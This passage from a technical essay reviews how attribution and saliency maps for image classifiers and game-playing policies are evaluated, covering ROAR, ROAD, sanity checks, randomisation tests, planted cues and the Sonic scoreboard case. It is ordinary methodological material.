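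But the formula for the data suggests another reading. Every input also contains some of a shared noise signal, which is typically about ten times as large as the signal about the label. The 12 other inputs help estimate and subtract this noise, so a fitted linear model will normally give them weight. Blanking them makes the model subtract the wrong amount and make mistakes. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model depends on these inputs, even though they contain no information about the label on their own. ROAR correctly showed that the data allow a retrained model to manage without them, because the four informative inputs are enough to cancel the noise among themselves.

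Retraining is also awkward for policies. Every frame the new policy receives would need an attribution map from the old policy, and the new policy would soon reach situations the old one never encountered. Training a network to imitate recorded actions would be easier, but it would test yet another model.

### When the mask gives the answer away

Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A perfect attribution map marks the object, and ROAR paints it grey. A new network can then classify every picture correctly from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy doesn't drop, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score.

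Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, used this example to introduce a general analysis. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are gone, and x′ the image after someone has filled the holes. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits that A reveals about B. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

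The left side is all the information about the class that a new network could learn from the filled image, and it largely determines the network's accuracy. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the class when the mask is already known, and it is the only term ROAR is supposed to measure. The second term is the information the mask gives by itself, and the third is the information the mask would still add when the filled image is known.

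In the left-or-right example, the mask reveals the class completely, so I(C; M) is 1 bit. The remaining pixels add nothing, so the first term is 0. The grey patch makes the mask visible, so the third term is also 0, and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling were undetectable, the mask would add 1 bit to the information in the image, so the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

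Masks from real attribution methods leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without pixel values. With masks from the leakiest method, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent on full images. This makes it more likely that the pixel positions in Carter and colleagues' 5 percent subsets also revealed the class.

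Leakage could also explain Hooker's most striking result, that attribution methods did worse than random. Unlike a random mask, a mask from an attribution method reveals something about the class. The retrained network can therefore be more accurate when the method chooses which pixels to remove than when they are removed at random, so the method scores worse than random even if it found the right pixels. It is unclear how much of the ImageNet result this explains, because Rong and colleagues measured the leak on much smaller pictures.

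Their remedy makes the replaced pixels harder to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the regularity. A small network could identify the replaced pixels almost perfectly with constant filling, but it made many more mistakes with the new filling.

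To see whether this helped, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least important pixels first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
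| Retraining vs none, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining vs none, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a constant, the leakiest of the four methods based on integrated gradients ranked worst if the most important pixels were removed first and best if the least important were removed first. Leakage would explain both rankings, because it keeps accuracy high in either order. High accuracy counts against a map when the most important pixels are removed first and in its favor when the least important are.

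Because retraining hardly changed the rankings any more, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. More importantly for our question, ROAD tests the original model rather than a retrained one. Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours works because neighbouring pixels in photographs are alike. In a game with flat colours and hard edges, a smooth patch might stand out almost as much as a grey one.

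Another kind of leak affects tests that keep only the marked inputs. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) points out that a map for one class tends to rank the evidence against that class low. Its example is a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance of readmission might appear to be 80 percent, compared with 55 percent given the full note. Similarly, a map for "accelerate" could leave out an obstacle and get an excellent insertion score, because the policy is more confident about accelerating without the obstacle. Jethani and colleagues evaluate maps with a separate model trained on random masks, so it can't learn what any particular method's masks reveal. Hase and colleagues object that such a model may not reflect the model people want to explain.

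### Cues that hide each other

Take a driving policy that brakes with probability

f = max(d, e)

where d is 1 if the tail lights of a car ahead are visible and e is 1 if its outline is. Both are visible, so d = e = 1.

| Removed | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| d | 1 |
| e | 1 |
| d and e | 0 |

Removing either cue alone leaves the output unchanged, so testing them one at a time suggests that the policy uses neither. If a map marks only d, its comprehensiveness is 0, the worst value here, and its sufficiency is also 0, the best value. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give each cue 0.5, because each raises the output by 1 whenever it is added first.

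Redundancy affects ROAR too, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledged. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) use the example review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an attribution method marks "great" and the tester removes it, a retrained model can still tell from "liked" that the review is positive. Their version, Recursive ROAR, computes a new attribution map after each retraining and uses it to remove more words. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should mark "liked". On medical notes about diabetes, which are repetitive, gradient maps beat random removal only in the recursive version.

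Madsen and colleagues used Recursive ROAR to test four attribution methods on eight text datasets with two kinds of model, and none was consistently best. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and rarely justified the extra computation. These results are a reason not to apply Hooker's verdict on gradient maps to every model and task. But each round of Recursive ROAR trains another model, so the later maps are less and less informative about the original model. Removing several plausible cues together, without retraining, is a better way to find hidden backups in a single policy.

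### Blurry maps and other objections

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another way to get a good ROAR score. They first compared removing randomly scattered pixels from photographs of birds with removing a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
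|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Under ROAR, a rectangular mask scores far better as an explanation than a mask of scattered pixels, even though neither contains any information about a model. When the missing pixels are scattered, most still have an intact neighbour, so a new network can largely fill in the picture.

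They then blurred real attribution maps with a filter that had no access to the network or the image, and so could not add information about the network. Blurring still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across unfiltered maps, a simple measure of blurriness accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already reported that smoothing its own map improved its result.

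Song and colleagues also prove that an attribution map can get the best score on the retraining test without containing any information about the model. In their example, an image has two random pixels and the label equals the first. A rule that always marks the first pixel reduces the retrained model's accuracy to chance, whichever pixel the original model used.

ROAR is therefore biased against speckled maps. This may partly explain why SquareGrad and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. Tests without retraining can have the opposite bias. When Muzellec and colleagues scattered the pixels of a meaningless blob, its scores went up, perhaps because removing scattered pixels disturbs a network that hasn't been retrained more than removing one solid patch does. A fair comparison therefore needs random sets of the same shape as the map,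 not just the same size.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing whole pixels. In their simplified analysis, a retrained network fails only when every pixel that separates the classes is gone. Suppose two images differ by 1 in one pixel, by 2 in another and hardly at all in a third. Maps of (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) then get the same score, because with either map two pixels must be removed before the network fails. Park and colleagues instead push each image a short way against the direction of the map and use a diffusion model to turn the result back into a realistic picture. This avoids leaving holes in the image, but the outcome also depends on what the diffusion model has learned about realistic pictures.

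### How the choice of filling changes the verdict

The breast MRI study in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much these choices matter for one model, a transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested attribution maps of the model by removing patches in four ways. Two methods filled the patches with black or white, which were more extreme than any value in the test scans. The third used the darkest value in each scan, and the fourth, attention masking, dropped the patches from the computation. The table gives deletion scores for a random order and three attribution methods, and lower scores are better.

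| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black filling, HiResCAM does no better than a random order, and the other two methods do barely better. With attention masking, all three clearly beat the random order. Someone who had tried only black filling would have concluded that the maps were random. The black patches seem to disrupt the network so much that their position hardly matters.

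The score also depends on which output the map explains. Grad-CAM normally makes a separate map for each class. When the researchers averaged its maps over the three classes, its score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, most of the way to random. The test set had only 116 scans and the classifier was right 57 percent of the time, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to other models. The effect of the filling is harder to dismiss, since the maps and the classifier stayed the same.

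### Maps that train for the test

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, introduced a method that trains maps to do well on the insertion and deletion curves. A second network uses an image classifier's internal signals to rank the pixels. Each training step keeps the top k pixels, with k chosen at random, and fills the rest with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts the ranking to raise the classifier's confidence in its original answer.

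On new images, the trained maps scored 0.494 for insertion minus deletion, averaged over four classifiers. RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the curves, scored 0.422, integrated gradients 0.374 and plain gradients 0.294. But the trained maps came fifth on one of the four classifiers, VGG16. On ConvNeXt, they scored 0.466 with black filling the gaps in both tests and 0.261 with blur, but they beat RISE and integrated gradients either way.

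Hase and colleagues had found something similar with text. When every method had the same computing budget, only a search that directly optimised the score consistently beat trying random sets of words.

Møller and colleagues defend the curves as a training target by citing the three fillings, the random k, and good results on other measures. For example, blacking out 17 percent of an image in the trained order was enough to change ResNet50's prediction, compared with 24 percent for RISE and 31 percent for integrated gradients. The trained order is useful if the aim is to find pixels that control the output when others are missing. But this is another removal test, and black was one of the fillings used in training, so the result isn't independent evidence that the maps show what the classifier used on the full image.

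A small example shows how the two can come apart. Let

f = max(a · b, 0.6 · c)

with all three inputs equal to 1, so that the output is 1. Removing c alone changes nothing, whereas removing a or b lowers the output to 0.6. Yet the order with the best insertion score starts with c. Adding c, a and b in turn gives 0.6, 0.6 and 1, which sums to 2.2, while adding a, b and c gives 0, 1 and 1, which sums to 2. The backup cue wins because it works alone. Subtracting the deletion score doesn't change the winner.

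When maps come from training or searching for high scores, a high score mostly shows that the optimisation worked. They would deserve more trust if they also predicted the effect of a change not used in their training, such as moving an object.

### What a removal result supports

If replacing the mountains in a frame of Enduro changes how the policy steers, the policy depends on that part of the frame, at least for that replacement. If the replacement was a black strip, the policy may only have reacted to the strip itself, so the effect should at least be larger than that of blanking other regions of the same size and shape. If it was a skyline from another moment of the race, it is much harder to dismiss the weight on the mountains as an error of the attribution method. But the result doesn't show whether the dependence comes from a helpful pattern, a memorised cue or a quirk of the policy's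 weights, or whether the policy depends on the other regions the map marks.

If the steering stays the same, that replacement doesn't matter for that decision. The policy could still be using the mountains if either they or the road edges are enough to steer by. A blur may also have left the outline readable, or the network may retain information about the mountains from earlier frames. The tester can check these possibilities by changing the skyline for several frames in a row, trying more than one replacement, and removing the road edges at the same time. If the policy still steers as it would with the real mountains, the tester can reasonably treat the weight on them as irrelevant to normal driving. A gradient map that marks the mountains might still be accurate, because the policy could react to some tiny change in them that none of the replacements included.

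Retraining without the marked inputs tests whether the game requires them. If a new policy drives worse without the mountains, they probably contain information that it couldn't get elsewhere in the frame. If it drives just as well, the game doesn't require them, but the old policy may still depend on them.

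## Comparison with chance, untrained networks and planted cues

An attribution map may be uninformative even if removing a patch of sky it marked changes how a policy steers, because removing any other patch might have changed the steering just as much. A tester can check this by repeating the measurement where the map should have no advantage, such as on randomly placed patches or on an untrained network. A tester can also train a policy on a cue that it has to use and see whether the map marks that cue.

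### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attribution methods by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers. They started at the output layer and worked down to the input, recomputing the map after each step. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others. If a method explains what a network has learned, its map should change a great deal under either test.

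In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, so it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses gave the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

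Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Grad-CAM scores coarse regions of the picture using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

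When Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, the result depended on whether they kept the signs of the scores. A linear model with four pixels shows why. With a baseline of zeros, each score is the pixel's value times its weight. If the pixels are (1, 1, 0, 0), the trained weights (2, −1, 3, 1) and the random weights (−1, 2, 1, −2), then the trained map is (2, −1, 0, 0) and the random map is (−1, 2, 0, 0). Both maps mark only the two bright pixels. Their rank correlation is 0.78 if we ignore the signs and −1 if we keep them. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird stayed visible through several steps of randomisation, while the signed correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

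In games with dark backgrounds, an integrated-gradients map with a black baseline can highlight a white ball even if the policy is untrained. It also gives a black patch of sky a score of zero, even if the policy would react strongly to a light there.

Sarpong and Commey describe passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests evaluate a method, not any single map. To check a single map, a tester can make the same map for an untrained copy of the policy. If the same patch of sky is bright in both maps, its brightness is not evidence of anything the policy learned.

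### Why some methods redraw the picture

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain why guided backpropagation survives randomisation. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random weights. A unit is on only if its weight vector w has a positive product with the input x, so the weight vectors of all active units point to the same side as x. The plain gradient is a sum of these vectors, each multiplied by a signal r that comes back from the output:

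∇f(x) = Σ r_i w_i, over the units that are on

With random weights, about half of the signals are negative, so the vectors largely cancel and the result looks like noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the units whose signal is positive, so it adds vectors that all point partly towards x. Their components perpendicular to x point in every direction and cancel, leaving a copy of x.

The map can closely copy the input. Suppose the input x has 100 elements and the method keeps 10,000 units with Gaussian weights and equal signals. The part of the sum along x grows in proportion to the number of units, while the part perpendicular to x grows only with the square root of that number. The cosine similarity between the map and the input is then about 0.99, where 1 means they are identical up to scale. For the plain gradient, the similarity is usually within about 0.1 of zero.

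Zheng and colleagues proved that the copying occurs in a wide one-layer network whenever the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and used a second theorem to argue that it continues from layer to layer. Their analysis covers methods that drop backward signals inconsistent with a layer's activity. These include guided backpropagation, RectGrad, which Kim and colleagues proposed for removing speckle, and a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output's score back through the layers. RectGrad's clean maps are therefore weak evidence that it marks what the network uses.

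They checked the theory on VGG16. Weights drawn evenly from a ring, which favour no direction, produced copies as good as those from Gaussian weights. Weights drawn evenly from a square, which favour its corners, produced noticeably worse copies. When they set most of the weights to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. So these methods do respond to the weights, but replacing the weights at random leaves the copying intact. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports an LRP variant whose maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 before and after randomisation of VGG16's last three layers.

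The maps of a trained network do not simply copy the input. In Zheng and colleagues' example of a bird on a branch, the untrained network's map showed the whole scene, while the trained network's map kept the bird's edges and lost the leaves and branches. They conclude that such a map shows which parts of the picture the network retains, not how much each part contributed to the answer. If they are right, weight on the sky in a guided-backpropagation map means that the policy has not filtered out the sky, but does not establish that it uses the sky to choose its actions.

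### How the pictures and the similarity measure affect the result

This also helps explain an objection that *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises against the weight test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. An untrained network's map and a correct map of a trained network will probably both mark the digit, so they can look alike even if the attribution method works perfectly.

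Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a correct map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one, they placed photographs from two groups side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. The trained network's guided-backpropagation maps marked the espresso, while an untrained network's maps marked both pictures. Plain gradient maps showed the same difference. Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, but Zheng and colleagues' account would predict this effect, since a trained network can filter out the baboon but has nothing to filter out of an image of a single digit.

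They concluded that guided backpropagation failed partly because of the choice of pictures, and that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Game frames suit this test better than pictures of single digits, because most frames contain many objects and only a few of them matter at any moment.

The more worrying objection for random-looking maps is that noise passes the test. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity partly with the structural similarity index, which compares two maps A and B patch by patch. One of its factors is

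(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the index, which is the best possible result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved a general version of this. A program that ignored the policy and printed new random numbers each time would do splendidly.

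Part of this advantage comes from the speckle in plain gradient maps. To measure how much, a tester can shift the frame by one pixel, compute a new map, shift that map back into alignment and compare it with the original. If the map changes about as much as it does when the whole policy is randomised, passing the randomisation test means very little.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. The lower layers work as before, and if they don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either. For this reason, uniform areas such as a lake and a lawn stayed irrelevant after randomisation in their example images. Skip connections have a similar effect, because they carry signals around the randomised layer. Randomising a layer of a ResNet-34 left its logits clearly correlated with the original ones.

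In a removal test that ranked attribution methods by covering patches with a blurred copy of the image, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat plain and integrated gradients, the reverse of their ranking under randomisation. This is a good reason not to choose a method by the randomisation test alone, though it doesn't vindicate guided backpropagation, because removal tests have their own biases.

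*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes. One averages over noisy samples to reduce the effect of speckle. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes after randomisation, instead of comparing maps. For a policy, randomising every layer avoids the problem of intact lower layers, and comparing signed scores avoids the problem with integrated gradients.

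### A test against random sets of inputs

A different control keeps the trained policy and randomises the choice of inputs. First, the tester decides how to measure an effect, such as the average fall in the probability of the original action when a set of pixels is replaced. Next, the tester measures the effect of the marked set and of n random sets, and counts the number k of random sets whose effect is at least as large. The p-value is

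p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

The 1 is added because the marked set counts as one of the candidates. If the map is no better than chance, the marked set is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1 sets, so the probability that it comes first is 1/(n + 1). For a marked set that beats 20 random ones, p is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048. Without the added 1, p would be 0, which is far stronger evidence than 20 comparisons can provide. The test is valid for any n, but more random sets allow smaller p-values.

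The comparison depends on how the tester draws the random sets. Given what Song and colleagues found, the random sets should match the marked set in clumping as well as size. An easy way to match both is to slide the whole marked shape to a random position in the frame, wrapping it around at the edges. Replacing the pixels should also change their values by a similar amount in both sets. Painting a plain sky in its own colour changes nothing, so the marked set would too easily show a larger effect than a random set drawn from there.

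Position is harder to match because games have a fixed layout. If the marked patch is in the sky, moving it to random positions will often put it on the road, where almost any change affects the steering. The marked patch could then score no higher than the random ones even if the policy depends on it. Comparing it only with other patches of sky shows whether it affects the policy more than they do. Comparing it with the regions that the same method marked in other frames shows whether the map is specific to this frame or the method always marks certain places.

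A large p-value shows only that the marked pixels matter no more than the pixels in the comparison, so the policy may still depend on them. A small p-value shows that the marked pixels together have an unusually large effect, though a few of them might produce it on their own. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one race provide much less evidence than a thousand from different races. It is safest to treat each race as one observation.

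Testing many patches creates false alarms. The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues score about 256 locations per frame, so if none of them mattered and a tester checked each at the 0.05 level, about 13 would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0002 here and requires at least 5,119 random sets per location. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by m, and accepts every location up to and including that one. On average, at most about 5 percent of the accepted locations are then false alarms, if the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way. A tester who picks one suspicious patch from the map needs no correction if they test it on different frames from those used to pick it.

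### When the cue is tied to the rest of the frame

Sliding shapes makes frames that never occur. A conditional randomisation test avoids this and needs only recorded play. We take many recorded frames, with the action the policy took in each, and measure how well the skyline predicts the action. Then we give every frame a new skyline, drawn from those that could have appeared with the same road and cars, and measure again with the recorded actions unchanged. Repeating the replacement and measurement n times gives a p-value by the same formula.

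If the policy ignores the skyline, the real skyline is equivalent to one more randomly drawn substitute and should predict the policy's actions no better than the others. If it predicts them better, the actions contain information about the skyline that isn't in the road and the cars.

The test's reliability depends on the quality of the substitutes. In a game, the experimenter may be able to have the program redraw the scenery, but with camera images the experimenter has to model which skylines go with which roads, and errors in that model can produce false positives. For a policy with memory, the substitutes also have to fit the earlier frames. If the road fully determines the skyline, every substitute is identical to the original, so k equals n and p is 1 whatever the policy does.

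### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain with MRI. The standard analysis of the time found places in the brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks often makes similar mistakes. They recommend running the whole analysis on a system known to contain nothing of interest and checking whether it still finds something.

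They used a copy of the language model BERT with random weights as a control. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its internal activity and whether each review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. This was the easy case, because they expected a correction for multiple comparisons to remove them.

A correction does not help with their next example. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from each layer of the trained BERT. Every layer did far better than guessing. They repeated this with 100 randomly reinitialised copies and used the formula above to calculate p-values from probe accuracy. No layer of the trained model was significantly better than the random copies. The input already contains words such as "awful", and enough information about them survives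 a pass through random layers for a probe to detect.

Even if the pixels marked by an attribution map affect the policy more than random pixels do, training may not have produced that dependence. An untrained convolutional network may already react more to edges than to plain areas. Méloux and colleagues suggest measuring how well the attribution scores agree with the effects of real interventions, both for the trained network and for many random copies. They call passing such a test a low bar. Several incompatible explanations can pass it, especially when a network has more than one way to reach the same answer.

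### A policy that plans delivery routes

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) used an untrained control to test a policy that plans delivery routes for 50 customers. The policy chooses one customer at a time, subject to limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi compared six versions, combining three ways of encoding the problem with two ways of handling the limits. Disturbing the single customer that the gradient map ranked highest changed the next choice in 46 to 52 percent of steps.

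Afifi then repeated the test on policies with random weights. The last two columns of the table give the average drop in the log-probability of the original choice.

| Encoder | Choice changed, trained | Choice changed, random weights | Ratio | Fall, trained | Fall, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47% | 27% | 1.7 | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| Graph | 49% | 12% | 4.2 | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| Graph with expert modules | 47% | 14% | 3.5 | 7.28 | −0.40 |

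Afifi concludes from the low ratio for the attention encoder that part of its map reflects the network's design rather than its training. The last two columns suggest a simpler explanation. A fall of 6.18 divides the probability by about 480, but a fall of 0.01 hardly changes it. An untrained policy probably finds many customers almost equally attractive, so a tiny disturbance is enough to change which one it ranks first. Its choices can therefore change often without depending strongly on any input.

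The comparison is also confounded by training, which makes a policy more sensitive to its inputs in general. The trained policy might therefore react more strongly to *any* disturbed customer, whether or not the map ranked it correctly. Disturbing a randomly chosen customer in the trained policy would control for this, but Afifi reports no such figure. Without it, we can't tell how much the map's ranking contributed to half the choices changing. The customer that the policy is about to visit may also often rank first, and disturbing that customer could change the choice even if the rest of the map were meaningless.

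Gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did equally well on this test, with average rates within 2 percentage points of each other. But for the attention encoder, the gradient map put about 60 percent of its weight on capacity and demand, while integrated gradients put the largest share, over 40 percent, on delivery times. Both can pass because the test changes all of a customer's inputs together, including demand and delivery time, so it doesn't test the claim on which the methods disagree. Changing only the delivery times would test that claim.

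Retraining adds to the uncertainty. Afifi compared versions that differed only in their random start. Their gradient maps agreed on the top customer about half the time and on the most important kind of information in 63 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the version, so the kind of information is more reproducible than the individual customer.

### Planting a cue

None of these controls shows whether a map would mark a cue that a policy uses. Greydanus and colleagues tested this by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three Atari games. One bright pixel in a row of dark ones showed which action a strong agent would take. They trained new agents to predict that action from these frames, and gave control agents the same training with random hints.

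After 3 million frames, all the agents played at or above human level, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the agents with useful hints from the controls by watching them play. In all three games, the blur maps showed weight on the hint pixels only for the agents with useful hints. Those bright dots above the playing field would have looked like an error to someone who didn't know about the hints.

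They also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents and asked which had the more robust strategy. From the videos alone, 35.5 percent chose the control agent, the correct answer, and 48.4 percent chose the agent with hints. When the students also saw the maps, 58.1 percent chose the control agent.

The control agents make this a strong result because they show that the method doesn't simply mark any bright dot at the top of the screen. The experiment doesn't show how much the other agents relied on the hints, because they could also see the game, and in some frames the map marked the ball as well. Giving those agents false hints for a whole game and recording the score would measure that reliance and also distinguish the two kinds of agent by behaviour alone.

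Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to force a network to use the planted cue. A cue that matches the label perfectly may still go unused. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, each with its own kind of background, they found that a network could be accurate using either the animal or the background alone, so nobody could tell which one the map should mark. They therefore took photographs of two bird species and assigned the labels by coin flip, so that the birds didn't predict the label. Then they altered only the images with a positive label, by adding a watermark, blur or pixel noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network could do better than guessing only by detecting the alteration.

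They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 of them exceeded 95 percent accuracy. For these 70, they measured the share of total attribution that fell inside the altered region. It should have been close to 100 percent, but no method achieved that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent in regions that covered 40 percent of the image, which is only about 3.3 times as much attribution per pixel inside the region as outside.

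This measure can give a small cue a low score even when the map marks it clearly. If a watermark covers 5 percent of the image and its pixels are ten times as bright on the map as the rest, it gets only 34 percent of the total, although anyone would notice it. So a low share doesn't always mean that a person would miss the cue. Small size explains less of the low share in the results for text. Zhou and colleagues changed every "a", "an" and "the" in beer reviews to "the" if the label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The network was over 97 percent accurate, yet these words got 8.6 percent of its attention weights, barely more than their 7.9 percent share of the text. In ten further training runs, their share of the attention varied but stayed low.

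The maps often marked a watermark that was present but missed the spot where one was absent. Zhou and colleagues counted attribution to the empty spot as correct, because a network can identify a negative image by the lack of a watermark. The gradients in BlockMNIST likewise correctly marked places where a digit could have been. A policy that accelerates because no obstacle is in view also relies on absence, so a correct map would mark an empty road.

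### From strong cues to weak ones

A planted cue is usually an easy case. The hint pixels were small, always in the same place and almost a complete answer on their own. They also suited the method, since a blur wipes out a single bright pixel. The mountains in Enduro are large and smooth, they move, and at best they give part of the information that the road also provides. A blur changes little inside a smooth area, so success with the hints is weak evidence that the method would measure the mountains' effect correctly.

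Zhou and colleagues varied how visible the cue was, for example by changing the size of the watermark's lettering. They found no consistent relation between visibility and attribution, except that SHAP detected watermarks more easily when they were more visible. This limits SHAP's usefulness for finding hidden cues, because people can find the obvious ones without an attribution map.

They also made the birds partly useful again by keeping the original label with probability r. A perfectly accurate network can then use both the birds and the cue, so the correct share of credit for each is uncertain. They calculated with Shapley values that the cue should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit. This is 100 percent at r = 0.5, but at r = 0.8 the correct share is between 70 and 100 percent, depending on how much the network learned from the birds. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as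 they should, but there was no such trend for the other alterations.

Failure on a strong cue is therefore more informative than success. A method that misses the only cue a network uses is unlikely to be reliable for a similar but weaker one, but even a method that finds it may miss a cue that is fainter, more spread out or partly redundant. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers try their chosen method on networks known to use certain features before applying it to the real network.

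A cue planted to test the method should resemble the one the policy is suspected of using. Before testing whether the real policy uses the mountains, an experimenter could shift the skyline slightly left or right according to a strong agent's next move, and train several policies in which this hint is correct 100, 80 or 60 percent of the time. Scrambling the shift would show how much each policy uses it, and the maps should put more weight on the skyline in the policies that use it more. The level at which the maps no longer distinguish these policies from controls with random shifts is roughly the weakest cue of this kind that the method can detect, so a map of the real policy that doesn't highlight the skyline can't rule out a weaker cue.

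## What tests on game-playing policies found

Games suit this kind of testing because an experimenter can change one thing on the screen and use the score to measure the effect on play. In several games, policies depended on parts of the screen that seem irrelevant to a person. Other tests found dependence that the attribution map showed inaccurately or not at all.

### The scoreboard in Sonic

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and tested them on 11 new levels. The agents earned reward by moving right. Blur maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures.

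The scoreboard and clouds do not affect what Sonic can do. But the training levels play out the same way each time, so the timer on the scoreboard shows how far along the agent should be, and the clouds slide backwards as Sonic advances. Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training reward of 5,000, which it could do by memorising which button to press at which moment. When they trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard, average reward on the new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, where the standard deviation between runs was 40.

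Like ROAR, both experiments used newly trained agents, a weakness because they don't measure how much the agent in the original map used the scoreboard. Showing that agent the wrong time halfway through a level would measure this. The experiments do show that the scoreboard alone is enough to master the training levels, so it would be odd to blame the attribution method for marking it. They also show that learning from the scoreboard harms performance elsewhere.

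Song and colleagues also studied why training does not remove such weight. In their linear model, the policy sees the same underlying state in two forms, one that is the same on every level and one that changes between levels. On a single level, any mixture of the two gives equally good play, and they proved for a simplified case that gradient descent does not remove the level-specific part.

A small calculation shows how large that share can be. Let the right output be a number s, let one foreground input always equal s, and let each of d background inputs equal s or −s, with random signs that stay fixed within a level. If gradient descent starts from zero weights and trains on m levels, with m below d, the foreground input gets a weight of about

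m / d

With 100 levels and 1,000 background inputs, the foreground supplies 10 percent of the output during training and the background supplies the other 90 percent. An attribution map that scatters its attribution over the background would therefore be right. On a new level the signs are different, and the output typically lands between −0.2s and 0.4s. Training would need about 1,000 levels to move all the policy's weight onto the foreground.

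### CoinRun and the number of training levels

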